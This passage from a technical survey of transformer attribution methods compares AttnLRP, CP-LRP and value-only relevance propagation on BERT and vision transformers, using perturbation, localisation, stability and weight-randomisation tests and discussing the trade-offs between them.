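| Method | SST, r | SST, ΔA | IMDB, r | IMDB, ΔA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
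| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On the single sentences, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP did slightly better in the perturbation test. On the full reviews, the correlations were nearly equal and CP-LRP did better in the perturbation test. That contradicts the LLaMa 2 result on reviews from the same website. BERT has no gated MLPs, and it adds its position vectors at the input, as a vision transformer does. Each of these differences from LLaMa 2 removes a likely source of AttnLRP's advantage.

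You and colleagues also switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in only some of BERT's layers:

| Layers with CP-LRP's treatment | SST, r | IMDB, r |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

They conclude that propagation through the softmax does the most damage in the middle and later layers. The results for SST support this. Switching only the last six layers gave a higher correlation than switching all twelve, and the most useful layer to switch was the tenth, which raised the correlation to 0.32. The results for IMDB support the conclusion only for the middle layers. Switching the last two layers reduced the correlation, and the best result came from leaving the last few layers unswitched.

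Combining the two methods can beat using either alone. On SST, using CP-LRP's treatment in every layer except the first raised $\Delta A$ to 0.98, compared with 0.83 for AttnLRP and 0.79 for CP-LRP. This combination was the best of more than thirty on one dataset, so some of the gain may be luck.

These experiments are hard to interpret because switching a layer to CP-LRP changes two things at once. It stops relevance at the softmax, and it gives the values all of the relevance instead of half. You et al. acknowledge that the comparison reflects both changes, yet they name the softmax rule as a major source of error. A third version, which stops relevance at the softmax but still gives the values only half, would show whether CP-LRP's gains come from leaving out noisy relevance or from giving attention more weight relative to the residual connections.

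The other difficulty is that they divided each map by its total before computing the correlation. A positive total leaves the correlation unchanged, but a negative total reverses the sign of every value in the map, and so the sign of the correlation. AttnLRP does not conserve relevance at the inputs, so negative totals could be more common with it than with CP-LRP. Some of the gap on SST might come from this division.

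### Two ways to write the same function

When relevance is split equally between the factors of a product, each factor's share depends on how the network groups them, as in the earlier example of $abc$. You et al. object that this violates implementation invariance, the principle that two networks that compute the same function should receive the same explanation.

Their example is the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4, so that the output and its relevance are 24:

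| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Leave-one-out does not depend on the grouping, because it uses only inputs and outputs.

The argument is correct, but it gives only limited support to value-only propagation. Suppose $x_3$ is the value and the other two factors determine its weight. Value-only propagation then gives $x_3$ all 24 points under either grouping, so it passes the test, but it gives nothing to $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are just as indispensable. AttnLRP's uniform rule would also pass if one applied it to all three factors at once, since each would get 8. You and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, which is to treat larger blocks of attention as a single operation.

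To see whether the problem occurs in practice, they built two small networks with attention but no softmax. The networks shared the same weights and differed only in the order of the matrix products. Both classified handwritten digits, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, with 85 per cent accuracy. AttnLRP's maps for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so an invariant method is not necessarily faithful.

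This experiment did not include CP-LRP. The result also provides little evidence about the size of the error in a vision transformer, where the softmax allows only one order.

### Other ways to measure faithfulness

The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* compares 13 attribution methods on eight image models, using the same data and settings throughout. One of its measures, faithfulness correlation, blanks out random groups of pixels and correlates the fall in the model's score with each group's total relevance. This measure hardly distinguished the methods, probably because random groups from all over an image contain similar mixtures of important and unimportant pixels, which leaves little variation for an explanation to predict.

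The benchmark does not compare the two treatments, because AttnLRP is the only LRP method in it. A small difference between CP-LRP and AttnLRP could easily go undetected by a measure that has trouble distinguishing much less similar methods. Rankings from convolutional networks also did not reliably carry over to transformers in the benchmark, which is another reason for caution about applying results from BERT to a vision transformer.

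*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* uses grammar to evaluate explanations without altering inputs, because the right explanation is known in advance. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must agree with "keys". Each method explains the difference between the model's scores for "are" and "is", and the paper measures, among other things, how much of the positive relevance falls on the subject. It applies this test to BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3 and includes both value-only LRP and AttnLRP. A third method, ALTI-Logit, holds the attention matrix constant, as value-only LRP does, but does not trace relevance back through the MLPs.

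The difference between the two scores is positive whenever the model gives the correct verb the higher score, which avoids the reversed signs that GPT-2's negative scores can cause. But the test assumes that the model used the subject to choose the verb form. If the model used a nearby noun instead, a faithful explanation would highlight that noun and lose points.

### Why the tests disagree

*Does Explainability Transfer?* attributes conflicting findings to inconsistent choices of replacement values, datasets and thresholds. For attention, there are more specific reasons, which the small heads from the worked example help explain.

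The effect of removing a token depends on how we remove it. Masking token 2 in the original head raises the output from 3 to 4. If we instead set its input to zero, and the key and value layers have no bias, its key and value stay at zero, so the token keeps its quarter of the attention and the output stays at 3. Value-only propagation gives the token zero relevance, which is correct for the second test but wrong for the first.

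The BERT experiment masked tokens, which stops them from receiving attention. Replacing pixels in a vision transformer leaves every patch token in place, and a blank patch still receives some attention. The two procedures would therefore measure different effects of the same patch.

Redundancy is another reason. In the head with two equal values, every treatment gives both tokens positive relevance, although masking one of them changes nothing. Masking both would leave the head with no content to pass on. This relevance lowers the correlation with leave-one-out, but it can improve the score in a test that removes tokens one after another. In a long film review, a critic who disliked the film usually says so more than once. On IMDB, a ranking by leave-one-out values scored 3.14 in the perturbation test, less than half the score of either LRP method. Agreement with leave-one-out is therefore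 a doubtful goal when the evidence is spread over many tokens, as it often is over the patches of an object.

Perturbation tests also use only the order of the relevances, while a correlation depends on their size. Consider the dog on a leash again and add a background patch that has no effect and no relevance:

| | Dog's face | Leash | Background | Correlation with the true effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
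| Fall in output without it | 3 | 0.78 | 0 | |
| Value-only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.165 | 0 | 0.99 |

The correlations are almost the same because the face dominates both. But only AttnLRP ranks the leash above the background, and this improves its score on a perturbation test by the same amount however small the leash's relevance is. AttnLRP's ranking can also be the worse one. If a shift of the keys gave the background a relevance of 0.2, AttnLRP would rank the background above the leash, and value-only propagation would not.

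The vision tests of Achtibat and colleagues rank individual pixels, while their language tests rank whole tokens. All 256 pixels in a 16 by 16 patch enter the network through one token. Much of a pixel score therefore depends on the order of the pixels within each patch, which the patch embedding rule affects a great deal and the attention rule probably affects less. This could partly explain why the attention rule makes so little difference in vision transformers. Replacing whole patches, with the gamma rule held fixed for both methods, would show whether relevance through queries and keys can add more than the gap of 0.13.

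## Effects on localisation, and the trade-off with faithfulness

Localisation tests compare an explanation with a mask, a hand-drawn outline of the object, while perturbation tests compare it with the model's behaviour. In a 2026 case study on ViT-B/16, a value-only method placed more of its relevance inside the mask than any other method tested, including AttnLRP. But this lead came mainly from a setting that sharpens the relevance map, and the same setting made the map less faithful and less stable.

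### Measures of localisation

The case study, in *Playing the Network Backward*, uses three measures. Attribution localisation (AL) is the share of a map's total relevance that falls inside the mask $M$, after all values have been made positive:

$$\mathrm{AL} = \frac{\sum_{i\in M}|R_i|}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

The pointing game, as used in the HiLRP benchmark, measures the share of images whose most relevant pixel lies on the object. Top-k intersection measures the share of the $k$ most relevant pixels that lie on the object. Here $k$ is 1,000, about 2 per cent of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

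All three measures ignore signs, so evidence against the class counts as much as evidence for it, provided it lies on the object. AL also depends on the object's size. A map with the same value at every pixel gets an AL of 0.3 if the object covers 30 per cent of the image, so AL scores are comparable only when they come from the same photographs.

AL depends on the amounts of relevance, while the pointing game and top-k intersection depend only on how pixels rank by relevance. If a map assigns a relevance of 3 to one object pixel and 1 to one background pixel, squaring both values raises AL from 0.75 to 0.9. The other two measures and every perturbation test give the same result, because the ranking has not changed.

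None of the three measures requires a map to cover the whole object. For example, a map with a single bright pixel on a dog's nose gets a perfect AL. Chefer and colleagues noted that it is unclear whether a map should contain all of the object's pixels or only the few places that decided the prediction. They added that complete objects are more useful for later processing and make a better impression on people.

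### What a mask can establish

An object mask does not depend on the model or the explanation. Comparing a relevance map with a mask requires no replacement value for deleted pixels, and the model sees only natural photographs. *Playing the Network Backward* gives this as one reason for choosing settings by localisation. A mask is also stricter than a bounding box, where relevance in the corners around the object counts as correct. If a photograph contains a dog and a cat, a map for "dog" that falls mostly on the cat is hard to defend.

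But a mask records where a person sees the object, and the model may have used something else. Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, warn that a segmentation of the object can overlook crucial evidence. In the gorilla study described earlier, relevance on nursing infants pointed to a possible shortcut. Scoring against a mask of the mother would have counted that relevance as an error.

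This is why localisation and faithfulness can conflict. Suppose a model gives a photograph a score of 10 for "boat", which is the sum of the contributions from five patches. Three patches of the boat contribute 4, 1 and 1, and two patches of water contribute 3 and 1. A map that assigns each patch its contribution has an AL of 0.6, while a map that leaves out the water has an AL of 1. Removing the two patches that the first map ranks highest lowers the score to 3, while removing the two that the second map ranks highest lowers it only to 5. The second map fits the mask better because it omits evidence that the model used.

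Queries and keys can cause the same conflict. In the example of the dog on a leash, the leash matters only because it directs attention to the dog's face. With a mask around the dog, the numbers from that example give these scores:

| | Dog's face | Leash | AL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output without it | 3 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Gradient×Input | 3 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.165 | 0.90 |
| Value-only | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |

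When relevance maps are scored against object masks, a method scores better the less relevance it assigns to background items such as a leash. Value-only propagation therefore has an advantage whenever the background influences where the model attends without supplying content through the values. It would not have this advantage if the influence on attention came from parts of the object instead.

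### Early segmentation results

The conflict did not appear in the early results for vision transformers. Chefer and colleagues tested ViT-Base on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects from 445 categories. They turned each map into a rough segmentation by marking every pixel above the map's mean as part of the object. The first two columns below give the percentage of correctly marked pixels and the overlap with the outlined object. The last gives the model's average accuracy as the most relevant pixels are removed, so lower is better.

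| Method | Correct pixels | Overlap | Most relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, down to the input | 51.1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.4 | 40.8 | 34.1 |
| Attention in the last layer | 67.8 | 46.4 | 24.0 |
| Attention rollout | 73.5 | 55.4 | 20.1 |
| LRP, stopped at the last attention layer | 76.3 | 57.9 | 19.6 |
| Transformer Attribution | 79.7 | 62.0 | 17.0 |

The six methods rank the same in every column, so methods that localised the object better were also better at finding pixels that affected the model's output. When methods differ this much in quality, a poor map fails both kinds of test. Full LRP scored low because of the propagation rules used at the time. In the 2026 case study, AttnLRP reaches a higher AL than Transformer Attribution.

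### The attention rule on its own

For the case study, the researchers used 50 classes from ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with pixel masks. They chose each method's settings using 50 images, one per class, and tested them on another 565. For each adjustable method, they selected one setting with the best combined rank on the three localisation measures and one with the best combined rank on three faithfulness measures.

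The value-only method adds controls to the composite alpha-beta rule. The most important is a temperature $\tau$, with relevance divided in proportion to each contribution raised to the power $1/\tau$. At $\tau = 1$ the rule is unchanged, and contributions of 3 and 1 receive 75 and 25 per cent of the relevance. At $\tau = 0.4$ they receive 94 and 6 per cent. Another control, described earlier, directs relevance away from tokens with unstable queries.

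At the setting chosen for localisation, with $\tau = 0.4$, the value-only method reached an AL of 0.711. Replacing its attention rule with the gradient fallback lowered AL to 0.624. This comparison favours the value-only rule, because the researchers chose the setting from 672 candidates that all used that rule, and they did not retune the fallback.

The swap also changed more than the path through queries and keys. The control for unstable queries acts on the attention weights in the backward pass, so it has no effect under the fallback. A separate series of tests in the same paper includes the value-only rule with this control turned off, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

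| Setting and measure | Gradient fallback | Value-only, control off | Value-only, control on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for localisation: AL | 0.624 | 0.671 | 0.711 |
| Pointing game | 0.743 | 0.818 | 0.825 |
| Top-k intersection | 0.672 | 0.758 | 0.788 |
| Chosen for faithfulness: AL | 0.543 | 0.546 | 0.549 |
| Pointing game | 0.729 | 0.727 | 0.770 |
| Top-k intersection | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.741 |

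With the control off, the advantage in AL at the first setting shrinks from 0.087 to 0.047. At the second setting, where $\tau$ is 0.7, the fallback and the value-only rule are practically equal on all three measures. Without sharpening, top-k intersection is 0.694 for the fallback and 0.699 for the value-only rule.

Blocking queries and keys therefore made a clear difference only with strong sharpening. Even then, the attention rule may not account for the whole 0.047, because under the value-only rule the temperature probably also sharpens how relevance is divided inside the attention block, whereas the fallback uses an ordinary gradient there, which the temperature does not change.

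### The lead over other methods

The next table compares the methods at the settings chosen for localisation. "Averaged value-only" averages value-only maps over 50 rotated, shifted or flipped copies of the image, much as DAVE does. The untuned composite rule has a temperature of 1 and no additional controls.

| Method | AL | Pointing game | Top-k intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 0.386 |
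| DAVE | 0.491 | 0.717 | 0.612 |
| Composite rule, untuned | 0.509 | 0.724 | 0.699 |
| GAE | 0.533 | 0.743 | 0.649 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 0.823 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.615 | 0.878 | 0.782 |
| LRP with the gamma rule | 0.644 | 0.873 | 0.816 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 0.809 |
| Averaged value-only, tuned | 0.698 | 0.855 | 0.836 |
| Value-only, tuned | 0.711 | 0.825 | 0.788 |

The tuned value-only method's lead in AL is statistically significant over every baseline. Its 95 per cent interval is 0.692 to 0.730, compared with 0.628 to 0.660 for AttnLRP. Value-only propagation alone cannot explain this lead, because DAVE and the untuned composite rule also hold the attention matrix fixed and score well below AttnLRP.

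The same study supports this with two networks that have no attention. On VGG-16, the tuned alpha-beta method scored 0.685 against the best baseline's 0.613, a slightly larger margin than on the vision transformer. On ResNet-50, it scored 0.719 against 0.711. Sharpening and the other controls can evidently produce a lead without any attention rule.

The lead also disappears on measures that depend only on pixel order. AttnLRP and LRP with the gamma rule both beat the tuned value-only method in the pointing game and on top-k intersection. With averaging, the value-only method has the highest top-k score, but its advantage over KernelSHAP is not significant. Much of the gain in AL therefore seems to come from concentrating more relevance on places that other methods also rank highly. The sharpening happens in every layer and can change the order of the pixels, so it is not quite the same as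 squaring a finished heatmap. Sharpening the finished maps of all methods by the same amount would show how much of the lead remains.

The gamma-rule baseline probably sends gradients through queries and keys. The paper specifies only that this baseline uses the gamma rule in all linear layers, but the baseline came from the software library Zennit, and an appendix describes an ordinary gradient through attention as the Zennit style. If so, a method can send gradients through queries and keys and still reach an AL of 0.644, as long as the linear layers use a good rule.

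The comparison omits CP-LRP with the gamma rule, the natural counterpart to AttnLRP. Nishankar and colleagues did compare the two attention rules on ViT-B and found that AttnLRP's softmax rule localised objects better. The researchers also tried 672 settings for the value-only method but only 15 for LRP with the gamma rule and 11 for AttnLRP, and they ran Transformer Attribution and GAE only as published.

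KernelSHAP's score of 0.961 in the pointing game comes partly from how the test handles ties. In KernelSHAP's region-based maps, about a thousand pixels typically tie for the highest relevance, and the image counts as a hit if any one of them lies on the object. When the researchers instead drew one of the tied pixels at random, KernelSHAP's score fell to 0.833. After they averaged every map over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, LRP with the gamma rule scored highest at 0.968, followed by AttnLRP at 0.926 and the tuned value-only method at 0.888.

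### The cost in faithfulness

The study's main faithfulness measure removes the most relevant pixels first and averages the class score over the first 20 per cent of removals. A lower average is better because it means the removed pixels mattered more to the prediction. AttnLRP scored 6.43 and the tuned value-only method 7.48.

After tuning for faithfulness, the value-only method was still less faithful than AttnLRP. Its score improved from 7.48 to 6.78, but AttnLRP's improved to 6.12. At these settings AttnLRP also localised better, with an AL of 0.629 against 0.549. These results therefore give a user who cares mainly about faithfulness no reason to choose the value-only method.

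Varying only the temperature, and leaving the value-only method's other settings as chosen for localisation, shows where the trade-off begins:

| Temperature | AL | Top-k intersection | Pixel removal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.461 | 0.629 | 7.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.506 | 0.715 | 7.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 6.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.801 | 7.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.812 | 7.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.711 | 0.788 | 7.48 |
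| 0.3 | 0.723 | 0.746 | 7.64 |

Sharpening improves both localisation and faithfulness down to a temperature of about 0.7, presumably because it suppresses noise. Below 0.6, AL keeps rising while faithfulness gets worse. At 0.3, AL is at its highest, but even top-k intersection is well below its peak. The method then places most of its relevance on a few patches inside the mask and gives little information about the rest of the object or the background. The researchers note that broader maps, which also highlight features of the surroundings, can be more informative to look at.

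AttnLRP shows a milder version of the same trade-off. Its two settings differ only in the epsilon used in the attention layers. Raising epsilon from 0.01 to 0.25 increased AL from 0.629 to 0.644 but worsened the pixel-removal score from 6.12 to 6.43.

Some of the apparent loss of faithfulness may come from the test. The Grad-CAM results in the previous section showed that removing compact regions can damage an image less than removing scattered pixels. This test uses only one order of removal, so it cannot cancel that effect. The study also includes a test that removes blocks of 39 by 39 pixels, which treats compact and scattered maps more alike.

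| Method | Pixel removal | Block removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.08 | 6.03 |
| Averaged value-only, tuned | 7.80 | 5.01 |
| Value-only, tuned | 7.48 | 5.11 |
| AttnLRP | 6.43 | 4.58 |

In the pixel test, the averaged value-only method achieves 17 per cent of AttnLRP's improvement over the plain gradient, compared with 71 per cent in the block test. The block test also continues until the whole image has been removed, which could explain part of the difference. AttnLRP does better in both tests, so the trade-off is real, but the pixel test probably exaggerates it.

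### The cost in stability

Sharpening also makes a map more sensitive to noise. Maximum sensitivity, the measure of instability described earlier, was 0.166 for the untuned composite rule, the best score of any method. Tuning raised it to 0.729, well above AttnLRP's 0.456.

The exponent helps explain the increase in sensitivity. At a temperature of 0.4, a 1 per cent increase in a contribution grows to about 2.5 per cent before the rule divides the relevance, layer after layer. The setting chosen for faithfulness sharpens less and had a sensitivity of 0.257. The averaged value-only method, tuned for localisation, had a sensitivity of 0.441. It also sharpens less, with a temperature of 0.5, so averaging may not be the only reason it is more stable. It takes 8.7 seconds per image instead of 0.17.

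### Transfer to Pascal VOC

Choosing among 672 candidate settings could overfit the value-only method to one set of photographs. To check this, the researchers applied the tuned method unchanged to Pascal VOC 2012, another set with pixel masks. They retuned the baselines on 556 examples from the new set, which gave the baselines an advantage. The test used 2,743 pairs of an image and an object class.

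| Method | AL | Pointing game | Top-k intersection | Pixel removal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite rule, untuned | 0.323 | 0.517 | 0.489 | 2.67 |
| AttnLRP | 0.404 | 0.602 | 0.542 | 2.31 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.413 | 0.729 | 0.575 | 2.67 |
| Value-only, tuned | 0.459 | 0.562 | 0.512 | 3.06 |

The tuned value-only method also leads in AL on the second dataset, so its lead is not specific to the first. But AttnLRP again beats it on both order-based measures and on pixel removal.

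The absolute scores are lower than on ImageNet-S, but the maps are not necessarily worse. The model can predict only ImageNet's classes, so the researchers explained the closest one, such as "sorrel" for a horse. Some maps may therefore explain a class to which the model assigned a low probability.

### Randomised weights

A heatmap can fit a mask without reflecting anything the model has learned. Objects in photographs often stand out from their surroundings, so a method that highlights conspicuous shapes would localise many of them. One check is to replace the trained weights with random ones, which should completely change a map that depends on what the model learned.

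For each method, the study computed the rank correlation between the pixels' absolute relevance before and after this replacement. A correlation near zero is best.

| Method on ViT-B/16 | Correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.003 |
| LRP with the gamma rule | 0.027 |
| AttnLRP | 0.124 |
| DAVE | 0.178 |
| Value-only, tuned | 0.450 |
| Composite rule, untuned | 0.454 |

Maps from the two versions of the composite rule kept more of their original structure than those from any other method. Their agreement with masks is therefore weaker evidence about the model. This may also explain the untuned rule's excellent stability, since a map that depends little on the learned weights may also respond little to noise.

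Value-only propagation is probably not the main cause. DAVE also holds attention fixed, and its correlation was much lower. On VGG-16, which has no attention, the correlation was 0.299 for the untuned rule and 0.341 for LRP with the epsilon rule. The rules for linear layers are a more likely explanation. The test was also incomplete, because the LayerNorms, the position vectors and the layers that compute queries, keys and values all kept their trained weights. Some of the surviving structure could come from them.

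*Playing the Network Backward* adds a second check, of the paths behind the map. For each image, it compares the probabilities of all backward paths in the trained and randomised networks, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For the composite rule, the distance rose to about 0.96, the level between two independently randomised networks. The paths had therefore changed almost completely, even though the maps remained partly similar. The researchers conclude that this difference is lost when the method adds up the paths that end at each pixel. They accept that this explanation does not make the heatmap suitable for finding faults in a model.

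### Magnitudes and a combined score

Vukadin and colleagues point to a weakness in rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately. In one of their small networks, two inputs of 1 feed two hidden neurons, whose sum is the output. The inputs contribute 2 and −1 to the first neuron and −5 and 6 to the second, so each neuron has a value of 1. A rule that uses only positive contributions gives all of the first neuron's relevance to the first input and all of the second neuron's to the second, so the two inputs receive equal relevance.

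The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which the case study uses, gives the same equal split. But the first input's contributions add up to −3 and the second's to 5, so the first input lowered the output. The rule loses this difference because it normalises the positive and negative contributions separately and ignores how large they were before they cancelled. Vukadin and colleagues propose absLRP, a rule that accounts for these magnitudes, and report better results than existing methods on VGG, ResNet-50 and ViT-Base. This kind of weakness could help explain why the untuned composite rule performs poorly, though the case study does not test it.

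They also object that researchers have no agreed way to combine scores for faithfulness, robustness and localisation. Their Global Attribution Evaluation tests faithfulness and robustness with gradient-based masks, then combines the results with a localisation measure into a single score. This makes methods easy to rank, but it requires choosing how much weight each part gets. In the ViT-B/16 case study, the tuned value-only method beats AttnLRP by 0.067 in AL but is worse by 1.05 points on pixel removal, so either method can come first, depending on the weight given to localisation.
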